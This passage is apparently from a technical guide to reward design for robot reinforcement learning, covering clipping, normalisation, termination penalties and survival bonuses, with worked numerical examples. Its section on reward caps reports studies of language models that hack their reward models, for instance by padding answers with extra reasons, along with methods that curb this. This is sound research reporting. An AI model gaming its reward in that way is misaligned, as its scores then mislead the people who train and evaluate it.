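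When the total reward is clipped to zero, PPO receives the same immediate reward for a mild violation as for a severe one, though later rewards sometimes differ. A robot that slams a leg into the ground may stumble and receive no reward for the next ten steps, and the critic can learn to predict that lost reward. Violations with no such consequence in the simulator, such as a torque spike that would wear out a real gearbox, add no further penalty once the total reaches zero.

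The clip also makes the objective depend on the control rate. If the code computed one reward for all four steps, gaits A and B would both have a raw total of −0.8 and a clipped total of 0, so bursts would have no advantage. Halving the time step has the opposite effect, because good and bad moments that previously shared a step can then be clipped separately. Multiplying the weights by the time step does not correct for this dependence. The advantage of uneven rewards also matters when someone adds noise before the clip (see the section on injecting noise).

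### Clipping a single term

Reward code also clips individual terms so they can't go negative, which can be useful. In AnymalTerrain, the air-time term is the time a foot spends in the air minus 0.5 seconds, counted when the foot lands. A short step with 0.1 seconds of air time scores −0.4 before weighting, while a foot that never leaves the ground scores 0. Under this term alone, a robot that can't yet take long steps scores higher by dragging its feet than by taking short steps. *MuJoCo Playground* clips this term at zero, which removes the penalty for short steps.

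*Shape Your Body* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) clips a similar term from the other side, setting positive values to zero. The term is the air time minus about 0.4 seconds, scaled to the robot. It penalises short steps but doesn't reward long ones, so the robot gains nothing by exaggerating its steps.

Clipping a reward term at zero causes problems when its negative values were meant to cancel its positive ones. LeggedGym-Ex's guide to custom rewards includes an energy-efficiency term that divides forward velocity by motor power plus 0.01, then sets negative results to zero. A robot that rocks back and forth earns reward on each forward swing and loses nothing on the way back. The division makes this worse by giving the largest rewards for movement that uses almost no power. Walking at 1 m/s on 100 watts earns about 0.01, while swinging forward at 0.1 m/s with the motors idle earns 10.

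Navigation code has the same problem when it rewards progress towards the goal and ignores retreat:

$$r_t = \max(d_{t-1} - d_t,\ 0).$$

When a reward of 1 per metre of progress is clipped at zero, a robot that walks one metre towards the goal, one metre back and one metre forward again earns 2 for one metre of net progress. It can repeat this until time runs out. If moving back earned a negative reward, it would cancel the gain from moving forward, much as in potential-based shaping.

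Discounting affects where the robot paces. Far from the goal, walking straight there brings the reward sooner than pacing. The incentive to pace is strongest just before arrival, because arriving ends the episode. Take a robot that moves at 1 m/s and alternates one second of retreat with one second of approach. With γ = 0.99 and 50 steps a second, doing this forever is worth about 0.75. If the arrival bonus is smaller than that, the robot walks to the goal and then paces in front of it. In a video this can look like trouble with the final approach, and someone might add another patch to fix it.

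Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described the best-known case in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). Their agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In early experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest. Randløv and Alstrøm also noted that riding a bicycle in circles of a certain size is very stable, so circling was also an easy way to stay upright.

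One fix is to reward only new best results. *MuJoCo Playground* does this for a robot arm picking up a cube. The guiding terms, which reward each stage of the approach, add reward only when their total exceeds its previous best in the episode. The robot then earns nothing for going back and forth after the first pass, and, without discounting, the guiding terms can never add more than the best total it reaches. The paper justifies the rule as a way to simplify tuning and put more emphasis on the rewards for lifting the cube and bringing it to the target.

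The formula as printed subtracts the largest *reward* so far, $\max(r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$, but it should subtract the largest *total* of the guiding terms so far. Suppose that total starts at 5 and later rises to 6. The robot earns 5 on the first step and 1 for the rise. The printed formula would then subtract 5 from 6 on every later step, giving the robot 1 each time for staying where it is. If the code stores the largest total instead, the robot earns nothing more until the total exceeds 6.

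Even when the code is correct, a navigating robot that is pushed back three metres gets no reward for walking those three metres again. Unless the robot's inputs include its best distance so far, the policy and the critic lack the information to predict that this stretch gives no reward.

### Survival terms inside and outside the clip

Several designs keep the benefit of clipping rewards at zero and try to limit the harm it causes. Published experiments that change only this part of the reward are hard to find, so the support for each design comes mostly from reasoning about how it works.

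Bohlinger and Peters train one policy to control up to 50 robots, among them quadrupeds, humanoids and six-legged machines. They use two survival bonuses, one inside the clip and one outside. Their reward is

$$r_t = \max\big(\text{tracking} + c_t\,(0.05 - \text{penalties}),\ 0\big) + 0.05\,c_t,$$

multiplied by the time step. The tracking terms add at most 3.0, and $c_t$ rises from 0 to 1 as the policy improves.

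The bonus outside the clip breaks the tie described above. When penalties push the clipped part to zero, a robot that stays up still gets 0.05, while one that falls gets nothing more. The bonus is only a sixtieth of the reward for perfect tracking, so standing still to collect it is a poor alternative to walking. The bonus inside the clip has less effect, since it only offsets a little of the penalties and the total reaches zero slightly later.

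Both bonuses are zero at the start of training. The robot doesn't need them yet, because the penalties are also zero and the tracking terms are always positive, so every extra step already adds reward. The clip has no effect until the penalties have grown.

This design doesn't penalize severe violations more than moderate ones. The penalty for tilting is 10 times the squared angle in radians. With perfect tracking and no other penalties, the clipped part of the reward reaches zero at about 32 degrees of tilt, and tilting further doesn't lower it.

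### Multiplying the task reward by a penalty factor

Ji, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator for Dynamic and Robust Legged Locomotion*, avoid negative totals without a clip. Margolis and Agrawal (2022) use the same form in *Walk These Ways*, and their code names the option `only_positive_rewards_ji22_style`. If p is the sum of the penalties as a positive number, the reward is

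$$r = r_{\text{task}} \cdot e^{-cp}.$$

The result stays above zero as long as the task reward does, so an untrained robot gains nothing by falling. Unlike with the floor clip, every increase in the penalty lowers the reward, so the learner can distinguish a bad step from a worse one. With c = 1, a penalty of 1 leaves 37% of the task reward and a penalty of 4 leaves about 2%.

Clipping still favours bursts. With c = 1, gait A from the earlier example scores 1.18 and gait B scores 2.41. Gait B also beats the clean gait C, which scores 2.0. This holds for any choice of c, because B receives 0.8 on each of its three clean steps, or 2.4 in total, and the fourth step can't subtract from that. Under any rule that keeps every step's reward at or above zero, a violation can directly remove at most the reward for that step.

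A designer who wants to penalize a violent moment by more than the loss of that step's reward can apply the penalty after the clip or end the episode. *MuJoCo Playground* ends the episode if a robot learning to get up or do a handstand exceeds a power limit, initially 400 watts. The robot then loses all its future reward, which is worth up to about 100 times the reward from one step when γ = 0.99.

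Multiplication also ties the size of the penalties to success at the task. A robot that stands still when told to walk at 1 m/s earns about 0.02 for linear tracking, so if that is the only task reward, even the harshest penalty can take away only 0.02. Such weak penalties are convenient early in training, when the robot should be exploring, but they are a poor way to express a safety limit, which should apply just as much when the robot is failing.

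A reviewer should check that every term in $r_{\text{task}}$ is non-negative, since some terms, such as the air-time term from AnymalTerrain, can be negative. If short steps bring the task reward to −0.4, a penalty of 1 raises the product to −0.15, so the penalty increases the reward for the behaviour it is meant to discourage.

### Phasing penalties in

The remaining approach is to start with small penalties and increase them as the robot improves. NVIDIA recommends this, adding penalties for jerky or forceful motion once the robot can learn the basic task. *MuJoCo Playground* adds penalties in stages. To teach a robot to get up, it trains with the power limit first, then fine-tunes with a penalty on joint velocity. For handstands, it adds penalties on joint acceleration and energy during fine-tuning and gradually lowers the power limit from 400 to 200 watts.

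*GeCCo* (Atanassov, Yu and colleagues, 2025) ties the penalties to the robot's performance. The robot, an ANYmal, has to place its feet on a sequence of target footholds. It moves up a curriculum level when it completes at least 10 sets of footholds in an episode and down a level when it completes fewer than 5. The penalties for wrong or broken contacts are scaled by 0.25 times the level, so they start at 0. A separate penalty for moving the feet too fast applies only after a certain level.

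The code also deals with one source of large negative rewards directly. When a new set of targets appears, all four feet can suddenly be in the wrong place even if the robot has made no mistake. The code therefore waives the penalty for any foot that was correct in the previous set and has not moved since. Without a time limit, this exemption would let the robot stand on its old footholds and keep collecting a survival bonus and a reward for body height, each with a weight of 10, so the code also ends the episode if the robot hasn't progressed to the next set within 8 seconds.

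The three example gaits show how the approaches differ. Falling immediately scores 0 in every row.

| Reward rule | Gait A (steady violations) | Gait B (one burst) | Gait C (clean, slower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | −0.8 | −0.8 | 2.0 |
| Floor clip | 0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Floor clip with both survival bonuses at full strength | 0.2 | 2.75 | 2.4 |
| Task reward times $e^{-p}$ | 1.18 | 2.41 | 2.0 |
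| Penalties at half weight, no clip | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Only the last rule makes all three gaits better than falling without favouring the burst. A and B tie at any penalty weight because the rule doesn't treat rewards below zero differently. Below 0.3 of the full weight in this example, both beat C, so the robot can learn rough habits in the early stages that it has to unlearn later. At full weight the rule gives the raw reward, so it causes no lasting distortion. But if the robot's gait still has a negative total by then, falling becomes attractive again late in training.

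A penalty curriculum also changes the reward while the critic is learning to predict it. The same state is worth less once the penalties have grown, and a critic without the current weight as an input can only learn an average across weights. Bohlinger and Peters avoid this by giving their critic the coefficient $c_t$ as an input. Return curves under a penalty curriculum are hard to interpret because the return can fall while the robot's walking improves.

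A schedule that depends on performance may also never reach the full penalties. With the GeCCo thresholds, a robot that keeps completing between 5 and 9 sets of footholds stays at its level indefinitely. The final policy is then trained with weaker penalties than those in the configuration file. NVIDIA advises checking that the agent reaches the hardest curriculum stage. For a penalty curriculum, that means logging the penalty scale alongside the return.

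## Upper limits, bounded terms and normalisation

Very large rewards cause trouble mainly in the critic. The critic learns by regression, so the further its prediction is from the return that followed, the larger the update to its network. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) analyses this for plain gradient descent. Updates to the last layer grow in proportion to the returns, but updates to all earlier layers grow with the square of the returns, because the error passes back through last-layer weights that have also grown. Doubling every reward therefore quadruples the updates to most of the network, and a learning rate that worked before may be far too high.

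Rare large values can disrupt training even when the average is modest. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained a small network to read binary numbers up to 1,023 and showed it the number 65,535 once every 1,000 samples. Plain gradient descent did best with a step size of about 0.0003, which was small enough to tolerate the outliers, but the error hardly fell between them. With normalised targets, the best step size was ten times larger. RMSprop, an optimiser that adapts its own step sizes, did about as badly as plain gradient descent.

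Most PPO implementations divide the advantages in each batch by their standard deviation, which protects the policy update from a uniform change in reward size. (An advantage is how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted.) However, an outlier then shrinks all the other advantages in its batch. If 98,304 advantages have a standard deviation of 1 and a simulator glitch turns one of them into 1,000, the standard deviation rises to about 3.3, and every other advantage shrinks to 30% of its size.

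### Clipping to between −1 and 1

The best-known remedy comes from DQN, the DeepMind program that learned dozens of Atari video games with a single set of hyperparameters. It clipped every reward to the range −1 to 1. This changes nothing in Pong, where each point is worth 1 or −1, but in Ms. Pac-Man it makes a ghost worth up to 1,600 points count the same as a pellet.

Most non-zero Atari rewards lie outside the range from −1 to 1, so an agent trained on rewards clipped to that range optimises how often it gets a reward and ignores the reward's size. It prefers ten rewards of 1, which still add up to 10 after clipping, to a single reward of 100, which clipping reduces to 1.

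Robot rewards mix events of very different importance, so the same clipping can do more harm there. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, a collision gives −5, and either one ends the episode. If staying put gives 0, trying a narrow gap is worthwhile only if the robot gets through more than five times in six. Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 reduces the collision penalty to 1, so the gap is worth trying if the robot gets through more than half the time.

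Clipping the progress term on both sides is risky too. Suppose the limit is 0.04 metres per step in either direction, or 2 m/s at 50 steps a second. A robot that leaps back one metre at 3 m/s loses only 0.67 and then earns 1 for walking forward again, a net gain of 0.33 per cycle. An upper limit alone doesn't create this exploit, because backward movement is still penalised in full.

### Rescaling the critic's targets

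Van Hasselt and colleagues developed Pop-Art to avoid clipping rewards in Atari games. The method leaves the rewards unchanged and normalises the targets that the critic learns to predict. It tracks the targets' running mean μ and standard deviation σ, and converts a network output n to the value σn + μ.

Updating μ and σ would by itself change every prediction the critic makes. If n = 3 while μ = 0 and σ = 1, the predicted value is 3. Should one large return move the statistics to μ = 5 and σ = 10, the same output would suddenly mean 35. Pop-Art prevents this by adjusting the last layer's weights w and bias b at the same moment:

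$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}\,w, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}.$$

In the example, the output becomes −0.2, which still represents 3. The method also limits the size of normalised targets, even when the rewards aren't known in advance. If the statistics move a fraction β of the way towards each new target, no normalised target can exceed √((1−β)/β), or about 100 for β = 0.0001. The objective doesn't change, because the rewards stay the same and the critic's output converts back to the original units.

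The tests used Double DQN, a refinement of DQN, on 57 Atari games. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that, leaving out the most extreme 5%, the typical gradient size varied across games by more than six orders of magnitude with raw rewards, almost four with clipping and less than two with Pop-Art. No single learning rate could suit all the games with raw rewards. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games, with a median difference of +0.4% and a mean difference of +34%. The clipped version also limited the critic's errors, so the differences in score may not be due to reward handling alone.

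The averages hide large changes in behaviour. In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher than the clipped agent. In Time Pilot, it learned to quickly shoot the mothership, which is worth many points, but scored lower overall than the clipped agent, which shot at anything that moved. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which makes both agents ignore anything more than a dozen or so seconds ahead. Clipping apparently compensated for this short horizon. Removing a clip from robot code may likewise worsen performance on a task because of a fault elsewhere in the set-up.

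### The exponential tracking reward

Locomotion code more often bounds individual terms through their formulas. The velocity-tracking term φ = exp(−e²/0.25), where e is the velocity error in m/s, cannot exceed 1. Its slope has magnitude 8e·exp(−4e²). PPO doesn't use this slope, so the last column of the table gives the extra reward a robot gets by reducing its error by 0.1 m/s.

| Error (m/s) | Reward | Size of slope | Gain from reducing the error by 0.1 |
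|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.039 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 1.36 | 0.11 |
| 0.35 | 0.61 | 1.72 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 1.47 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 0.018 | 0.15 | 0.021 |
| 1.5 | 0.0001 | 0.0015 | 0.0003 |
| 2.0 | 0.0000001 | 0.000002 | 0.0000004 |

The tracking term's signal is strongest at an error of about 0.35 m/s and almost gone by 1.5 m/s. A robot that stands still under a command of 1.5 m/s gains 0.0003 per second by starting to move at 0.1 m/s. In the nine-term reward from the first section, a vertical bounce of just 0.01 m/s subtracts 0.0004 per second, which outweighs that gain. The reward therefore doesn't favour starting with a slow walk, and random exploration would have to produce a fast walk before the tracking term made a difference.

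One remedy is to widen the kernel. With a width of 1.0 instead of 0.25, the same first 0.1 m/s adds 0.035 to the reward. But a robot that stands still under a command of 0.5 m/s then gets 78% of the full tracking reward, up from 37%. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*, a 2026 paper, limits this side effect by widening the kernel only for fast commands, and more on harder levels. It widens the kernel there because its robot often failed to follow fast commands on waves, stairs and obstacles. The printed formula gives the larger width the most weight at the slow end of the speed range, so anyone copying it should swap the two factors and divide by the length of the range.

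Another remedy is a kernel with a heavier tail. In *DeepWalk*, Rodriguez and Behnke (2021) trained a humanoid with the function

$$K(x) = \frac{2}{e^{lx} + e^{-lx}},$$

where l sets the width. With l = 3.3 it matches the usual kernel at an error of 0.5 m/s, but at 1.5 m/s the gain from a 0.1 m/s improvement is about 0.006, some 20 times larger. Rodriguez and Behnke also raised the commanded speeds gradually during training, which helps to keep errors in the range where the reward responds to them.

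The kernel is also flat at zero error, which matters when the robot should stand still. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a humanoid that crept forward on every zero command. The kernel still gave it 0.85 at a drift of 0.2 m/s. Let g(v) be everything else that drifting at speed v adds to the return, for instance because stepping slightly forward is easier than balancing on the spot. The total is

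$$f(v) = e^{-v^2/\sigma^2} + g(v), \qquad f'(0) = g'(0),$$

because the kernel contributes no slope at zero. If g′(0) is positive, however small, some drift beats standing still. With g(v) = 0.4v and the usual width, the best speed is about 0.05 m/s.

A penalty of λ|v| fixes this when λ exceeds g′(0), because its slope stays constant as |v| approaches zero. The humanoid's designers added such a penalty with a weight of 1.5, applied only when the command was zero, and then measured a drift of 0.01 to 0.04 m/s.

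### The velocity-slack bonus

The exponential tracking reward gives a weak signal when the error is large, which can keep a robot from learning to cross obstacles. In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 90 cm humanoid to cross stepping stones and balance beams on a velocity command. With the exponential tracking reward alone, the robot stopped in front of the obstacle to avoid falling and never learned to cross. The usual fix is a reward for reaching a position beyond the obstacle, but this robot has no odometry to estimate its position. Chen and colleagues instead added a bonus for keeping forward speed between 0.3 and 1.5 times the commanded speed. The bonus has a weight of 1.5, compared with 2 for linear velocity tracking.

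With the usual kernel width and a command of 1 m/s, a robot that stands still earns 0.04 per second from these two terms. Moving forward at 0.3 m/s earns 1.78, and perfect tracking earns 3.5. The robot can therefore slow down to place its feet and still earn about half the maximum, which makes some risk of falling worthwhile.

The band has sharp edges. At 0.29 m/s the robot receives only 0.27, so the bonus does not guide a stationary robot towards 0.3 m/s until exploration happens to reach that speed. The ratio is also undefined for a zero command, so the code must handle that case. Because the bonus depends on speed, a robot could collect it by walking in circles in front of the obstacle. Chen and colleagues' reward includes a heading penalty and a turning-rate term that discourage this. Anyone reusing the bonus should check that their own reward has similar terms.

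The trained policy crossed stepping stones in 99.9% of simulated trials, but none of the ablations removes only the bonus. The evidence for the bonus is the researchers' account of what happened without it.

On parkour terrain, *PROOF* (2026) relaxes tracking only when the robot moves forward faster than commanded. It caps the excess speed at 0.1 m/s when computing the error, so a robot told to walk at 0.5 m/s that moves at 2 m/s still earns 0.96 of the full tracking reward. This is reasonable for a jump that needs a run-up, but it leaves other reward terms to limit the speed.

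### Dividing by a running standard deviation

Some training code rescales the reward function's output instead. The VecNormalize wrapper in Stable-Baselines3, a widely used reinforcement learning library, keeps a discounted running sum of rewards for each simulated robot and estimates the standard deviation σ of these sums. By default it then passes on

$$r' = \text{clip}(r/\sigma,\ -10,\ 10).$$

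The reward normaliser doesn't subtract the mean, because that would shift every reward by a constant, which changes the objective when episodes vary in length. Suppose the average reward is 1.0 per step and a robot on difficult ground earns 0.8. After subtraction it earns −0.2 per step, so ending the episode by falling over gives a higher return than carrying on. Some code clips the total reward at zero to prevent this, and subtracting the mean would bring the negative rewards back. Pop-Art can subtract a mean safely because it adds the mean back when it reads the critic's prediction.

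Dividing the reward by σ causes problems only because σ changes as the robot learns. The standard deviation of the running sums might be 0.5 early on, when every robot falls within a second, and 2 once some robots walk while others still fall. The same second of good walking then gives the learner a quarter of the reward it did before, and an entropy bonus with a fixed weight counts for four times as much relative to the reward. The critic's old predictions are four times too high until it relearns them, because the wrapper doesn't correct the critic's last layer as Pop-Art does.

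The drift slows because VecNormalize averages over all of training so far. After a long run, a new stage of a penalty curriculum barely changes σ. If someone resumes training from a checkpoint without the saved statistics, σ resets and the reward scale jumps.

Clipping after the division creates a limit of 10σ in the original units, so the limit changes with σ. While σ is 2, a one-off penalty of 50 for falling reaches the learner as −10, the same as a penalty of 20. Raising the penalty to 100 would make no difference except through its effect on σ. If σ later rises to 5, the full penalty of 50 is within the limit. The logs should therefore include σ and the share of rewards that hit the limit.

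*Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (Sullivan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) relays an objection to dividing by σ from the developers of DreamerV3, a learning method that trains on imagined experience. When rewards are sparse, σ is small and the division amplifies noise. DreamerV3 instead divides by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of returns, and only when that gap exceeds 1. This threshold may rarely matter in robot code that multiplies rewards by the time step. The tracking terms in the nine-term reward add at most 0.03 per step, which gives a return of at most 3 at γ = 0.99.

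Sullivan and colleagues added this and DreamerV3's other scaling methods to PPO and tested them on the 57 Atari games and on 35 simulated control tasks. On Atari without reward clipping, the full set recovered most of the performance that PPO has with clipping. With clipping, it made little difference. On the control tasks, every method did about as well as ordinary PPO or slightly worse. Those tasks are the closest match to a locomotion reward with bounded terms, because their rewards are well scaled and their maximum return is 1,000. The methods would therefore probably help little with such a reward.

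Symlog was the most effective method on unclipped Atari. It trains the critic on sign(x)·ln(|x| + 1) instead of the return x, then reverses the transformation when reading the prediction. This compresses large returns without changing the rewards, but it biases the critic when returns are random. If a return is equally likely to be 0 or 100, a critic trained with squared error on the compressed scale predicts about 9, although the average is 50.

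### Caps as a defence against reward hacking

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) lists capping the reward as one possible defence against agents that cheat. According to the paper, a cap can prevent extreme strategies that rarely succeed but earn an enormous reward when they do, but it can't stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes so that it sees no dirt.

A cap on the progress reward per step can stop a walking robot from exploiting rare, very large rewards, but not from repeatedly collecting ordinary ones. Suppose that jamming a foot into a stair makes the simulator throw the robot forward once in a hundred tries, for a progress reward of 1,000, and that the other tries earn nothing. This averages 10 per try, more than the 8 earned by walking the course. A cap of 0.04 per step reduces that average to almost nothing. The cap is easy to set because the robot's top speed determines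 the most it can earn per step by walking normally. But if the progress reward ignores retreat, a robot can pace back and forth without ever earning more in one step than it would by walking normally, so any cap that affects pacing would also affect normal walking.

Every term in Rodriguez and Behnke's reward lies between 0 and the length of the time step, but the reward was still easy to exploit. They had to start with a low weight on velocity tracking, because otherwise the robot would have learned to tip forward and fall, which briefly matches the commanded speed.

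*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* adds that the cap may need to apply to the total reward instead of each step. In CoastRunners, a limit on the points for each target would leave the boat circling. A limit on the whole episode's points would at least make circling worthless once the boat reached that limit. The policy and critic would then need the running total as an input, because the value of a state would depend on it. The code should also end the episode at the limit, because nothing the agent does afterwards affects its reward.

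Recent evidence on capping comes mostly from language models. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained one with PPO on scores from a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer. Without a limit, the scores kept rising while the answers got worse, until the trained model won 0.1% of length-adjusted comparisons with the model it started from. A fixed ceiling on the score reduced the problem. Passing the score through an S-shaped curve centred on the score of a reference answer worked best, and the resulting model won 71%. When scores were clipped to within one standard deviation of their running mean, the model won none, perhaps because the clipping range rose along with the exploited scores. The reward model was least reliable at the top of its range, where a fixed limit helps. Part of the benefit may also come from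 a steadier critic. The curve helped less with GRPO, which has no critic, and in one model it slowed the reward hacking without stopping it.

Limiting a reward does not help when bad behaviour already scores near the maximum. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain the decisions of access-control rules, a task where a program can compute exactly which reasons mattered. One bounded reward checked only whether the cited reasons were sufficient, so the model padded its answers, in one case citing eight reasons when only three determined the decision. That reward reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Another reward gave full marks for stating the right decision. The model reached the maximum almost at once and learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward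 Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) had more success by using a second language model to find exploits during training and write a penalty for each. In a counselling task, this method achieved a final score of 3.80 on an outside benchmark, compared with 3.37 for training on the reward model alone.

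## Termination penalties, survival bonuses and fallback values

Ending the episode at a fall discourages falling only if the robot would otherwise have earned positive reward. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to copy motion clips, ends the episode when a part such as the torso or head touches the ground, and relies on the lost reward to discourage falls. A robot that loses reward at every step, such as the untrained one in the section on clipping, gets a higher total reward by falling.

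Letting the episode continue after a fall is rarely a good solution. According to *DeepMimic*, the early training data would then consist mostly of characters struggling on the ground, and the network would use much of its capacity on those states. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) compared ending the episode after a fall with letting it continue on three standard simulated tasks, Hopper, Walker and Humanoid. Two learning algorithms learned to move only when a fall ended the episode.

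### The agent that falls at once

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) plotted the optimisation landscape for a simulated pendulum that has to stay upright. When the reward was made up of penalties, ending the episode early created a false optimum in which the pendulum fails quickly and incurs no further penalties. With non-negative rewards, the same termination rule made the optimisation easier.

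The collapse in episode length that NVIDIA warns about appears in training logs alongside an improving reward. A user on NVIDIA's developer forum described this in *Train Custom Robot Dog with RL Locomotio*, after adapting the Isaac Lab settings for the Unitree A1 to a home-built robot dog. The reward rose from very low to around zero, which on its own would have looked like learning, but the episode length fell from high to almost nothing. In the videos, the robot thrashed its legs as soon as it appeared and hit the ground.

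The thread contains no diagnosis, but the curves fit an agent that has learned to end the episode better than they fit a robot that spawns partly inside the floor, which would have had short episodes from the first iteration. Sabatini and colleagues list reward weights for the A1 that include no termination penalty. If the user's copy had none either, the agent would have lost less reward by falling early whenever the net reward per step was negative.

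Two small tasks in *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic environments, can reveal this kind of hidden bias in a training pipeline. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in one task, so a correct learner keeps going, and −1 in the other, so it ends the episode immediately. If the learner ends the episode early in both, something in the pipeline, such as a wrapper that subtracts a constant, is making it treat every step as a penalty.

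### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a robot loses c per step and pays a penalty P when it falls. If it falls after k more steps, its return is

$$-c\,\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^k P = -C + \gamma^k (C - P), \qquad C = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

C is the total penalty for continuing forever. If the termination penalty P is smaller than C, the return is highest when the robot falls immediately (k = 0). If P is larger than C, every extra step before the fall raises the return. The threshold therefore applies even to an untrained robot that can delay a fall but not avoid it.

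At a loss of 0.1 per step and γ = 0.99, the discounted loss from carrying on indefinitely, C, is 10, so a termination penalty of 5 leaves falling 5 better than carrying on. Tripling the other penalties raises the loss to 0.3 per step and C to 30, so a termination penalty of 15 that was large enough before is now too small. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.995 also doubles C, without any change to the reward code.

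The loss also varies from state to state. In *AGILE*, a workflow for training humanoids, Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues (2026) give the general condition that the penalty, as a negative number, must be below the value of every state in which the episode can end. Those values shift during training, so a hand-tuned penalty is fragile, but a rough estimate of them is easy to get by running the untrained policy with terminations switched off and dividing its average loss per step on the worst terrain by 1 − γ.

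### Penalties and bonuses in published configurations

Sabatini and colleagues use a falling penalty of 200 for the H1 and G1 humanoids. Their printed formula has no time-step factor, but Isaac Lab, the framework they train in, multiplies every weight by the time step. At 0.02 seconds per step, a fall therefore reduces the reward by 4. This is below the threshold of 10, so a robot that loses 0.1 per step would still do better by falling.

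When the code multiplies all terms by the time step, the factor cancels from the comparison. The penalty weight then has to exceed the loss per second divided by 1 − γ, so at γ = 0.99 a weight of 200 protects against a loss of up to 2 per second. Sabatini and colleagues use γ = 0.97 for their other algorithm, soft actor-critic, where the same weight protects against a loss of up to 6 per second. If someone copies the 200 into code that scales the running terms but not the penalty, the penalty becomes 50 times as strong as intended.

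A survival bonus is the other common remedy. Isaac Lab's version, `is_alive`, returns 1 on every step where the robot hasn't failed. If the training code handles time-outs correctly, a bonus of b per step gives the same objective, up to a constant, as a falling penalty of b/(1−γ), which is the discounted value of the bonuses a robot loses by falling. The choice can still affect the critic, which has to predict small, steady rewards in one case and a rare, large penalty in the other.

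This makes it possible to compare settings that look unrelated. A third-party *Parameter Tuning Guide* for the G1 lists a survival bonus of 0.15. *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions* (Asai, Noda and Morimoto, 2025) rewards a simulated one-legged robot with 1 per step for staying up and at most 1 for forward speed.

| Configuration | Setting | As a survival bonus | Maximum for linear speed |
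|---|---|---|---|
| Sabatini and colleagues, H1 and G1, γ = 0.99 | −200 for a fall | 2.0 per second | 1.0 per second |
| The same, γ = 0.97 | −200 for a fall | 6.0 per second | 1.0 per second |
| *Parameter Tuning Guide*, G1 | 0.15 for staying up | 0.15 per second | 1.0 per second |
| Asai and colleagues, one-legged robot | 1 for staying up | 1 per step | 1 per step |

The incentive to stay up, relative to the reward for speed, varies 40-fold across the table. No single value can be right for every robot, because the size needed depends on how negative the rest of the reward is.

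Survival bonuses also distort reported scores. According to *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, the standard bonus adds 1,000 to the return over a full episode on Hopper and Walker, and 5,000 on Humanoid, so a Hopper score of 1,000 may come from a robot that never moved. In Asai and colleagues' task, a robot that stands still for the whole trial earns about half the maximum return. They count any trial without a fall as a success, which would include a trial where the robot stands still, so the return is better evidence of walking. Their muscle-based controller, choosing five actions a second, reached 91% of the maximum return.

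### Robots that stand still

In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a simulated two-legged walker with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step, using ten random seeds for each, and excluded the bonus when scoring the results. The default of 1 clearly performed best. The walker got stuck falling forward when there was no bonus, and balanced without ever taking a step when the bonus was 5. At their discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 5 is equivalent to a penalty of about 500 for each fall.

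Not every agent needs a survival bonus. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* removed the bonus during training, and its agents still learned to move as long as falls ended the episode. The difference probably comes from the other reward terms. Reda and colleagues' walker was also penalized for control effort, unnecessary collisions and approaching its joint limits, which would have lowered the reward for early steps.

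Standing still is especially easy for a policy that outputs target joint positions, as most current walking policies do, because one constant set of targets can hold the robot upright. Reda and colleagues found that such policies got stuck more easily than ones that output torques. They fixed this without changing the reward, by first training the walker from a wide range of starting poses, where a fixed posture presumably fails more often, and returning to the normal starting pose once it had learned a basic gait.

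A calculation with the H1's tracking weights, 1.0 for linear and 1.0 for angular velocity, shows how a falling penalty discourages first attempts at walking. Suppose the robot should walk straight ahead at 1 m/s. Standing still earns the angular reward and almost none of the linear one. Walking earns both until the robot falls. With γ = 0.99 and no other terms, walking beats standing only if the robot stays up for at least

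- 1.4 seconds with no falling penalty,
- 2.8 seconds with a weight of −200 multiplied by the time step,
- 9.2 seconds with a penalty of −200 added unscaled.

Early in training, a policy may find a gait that lasts three seconds, but it is much less likely to find one that lasts nine by chance. Until it does, PPO reinforces standing over walking.

### Navigators that freeze

A robot that has to reach a goal without hitting anything faces the same choice. Suppose the goal is worth 10, a collision costs K and ends the episode, and waiting costs 0.01 per step, or 1 in total at γ = 0.99. If an attempt succeeds with probability q, and leaving travel time aside, trying beats waiting when

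$$10q - (1-q)K > -1.$$

A robot that succeeds 20% of the time should try only if the collision penalty K is below 3.75. The limit rises to 12 at a 50% success rate and 100 at 90%. A penalty of 50 would therefore deter a beginner from trying but not a competent robot, which is an argument for increasing the penalty as the success rate improves.

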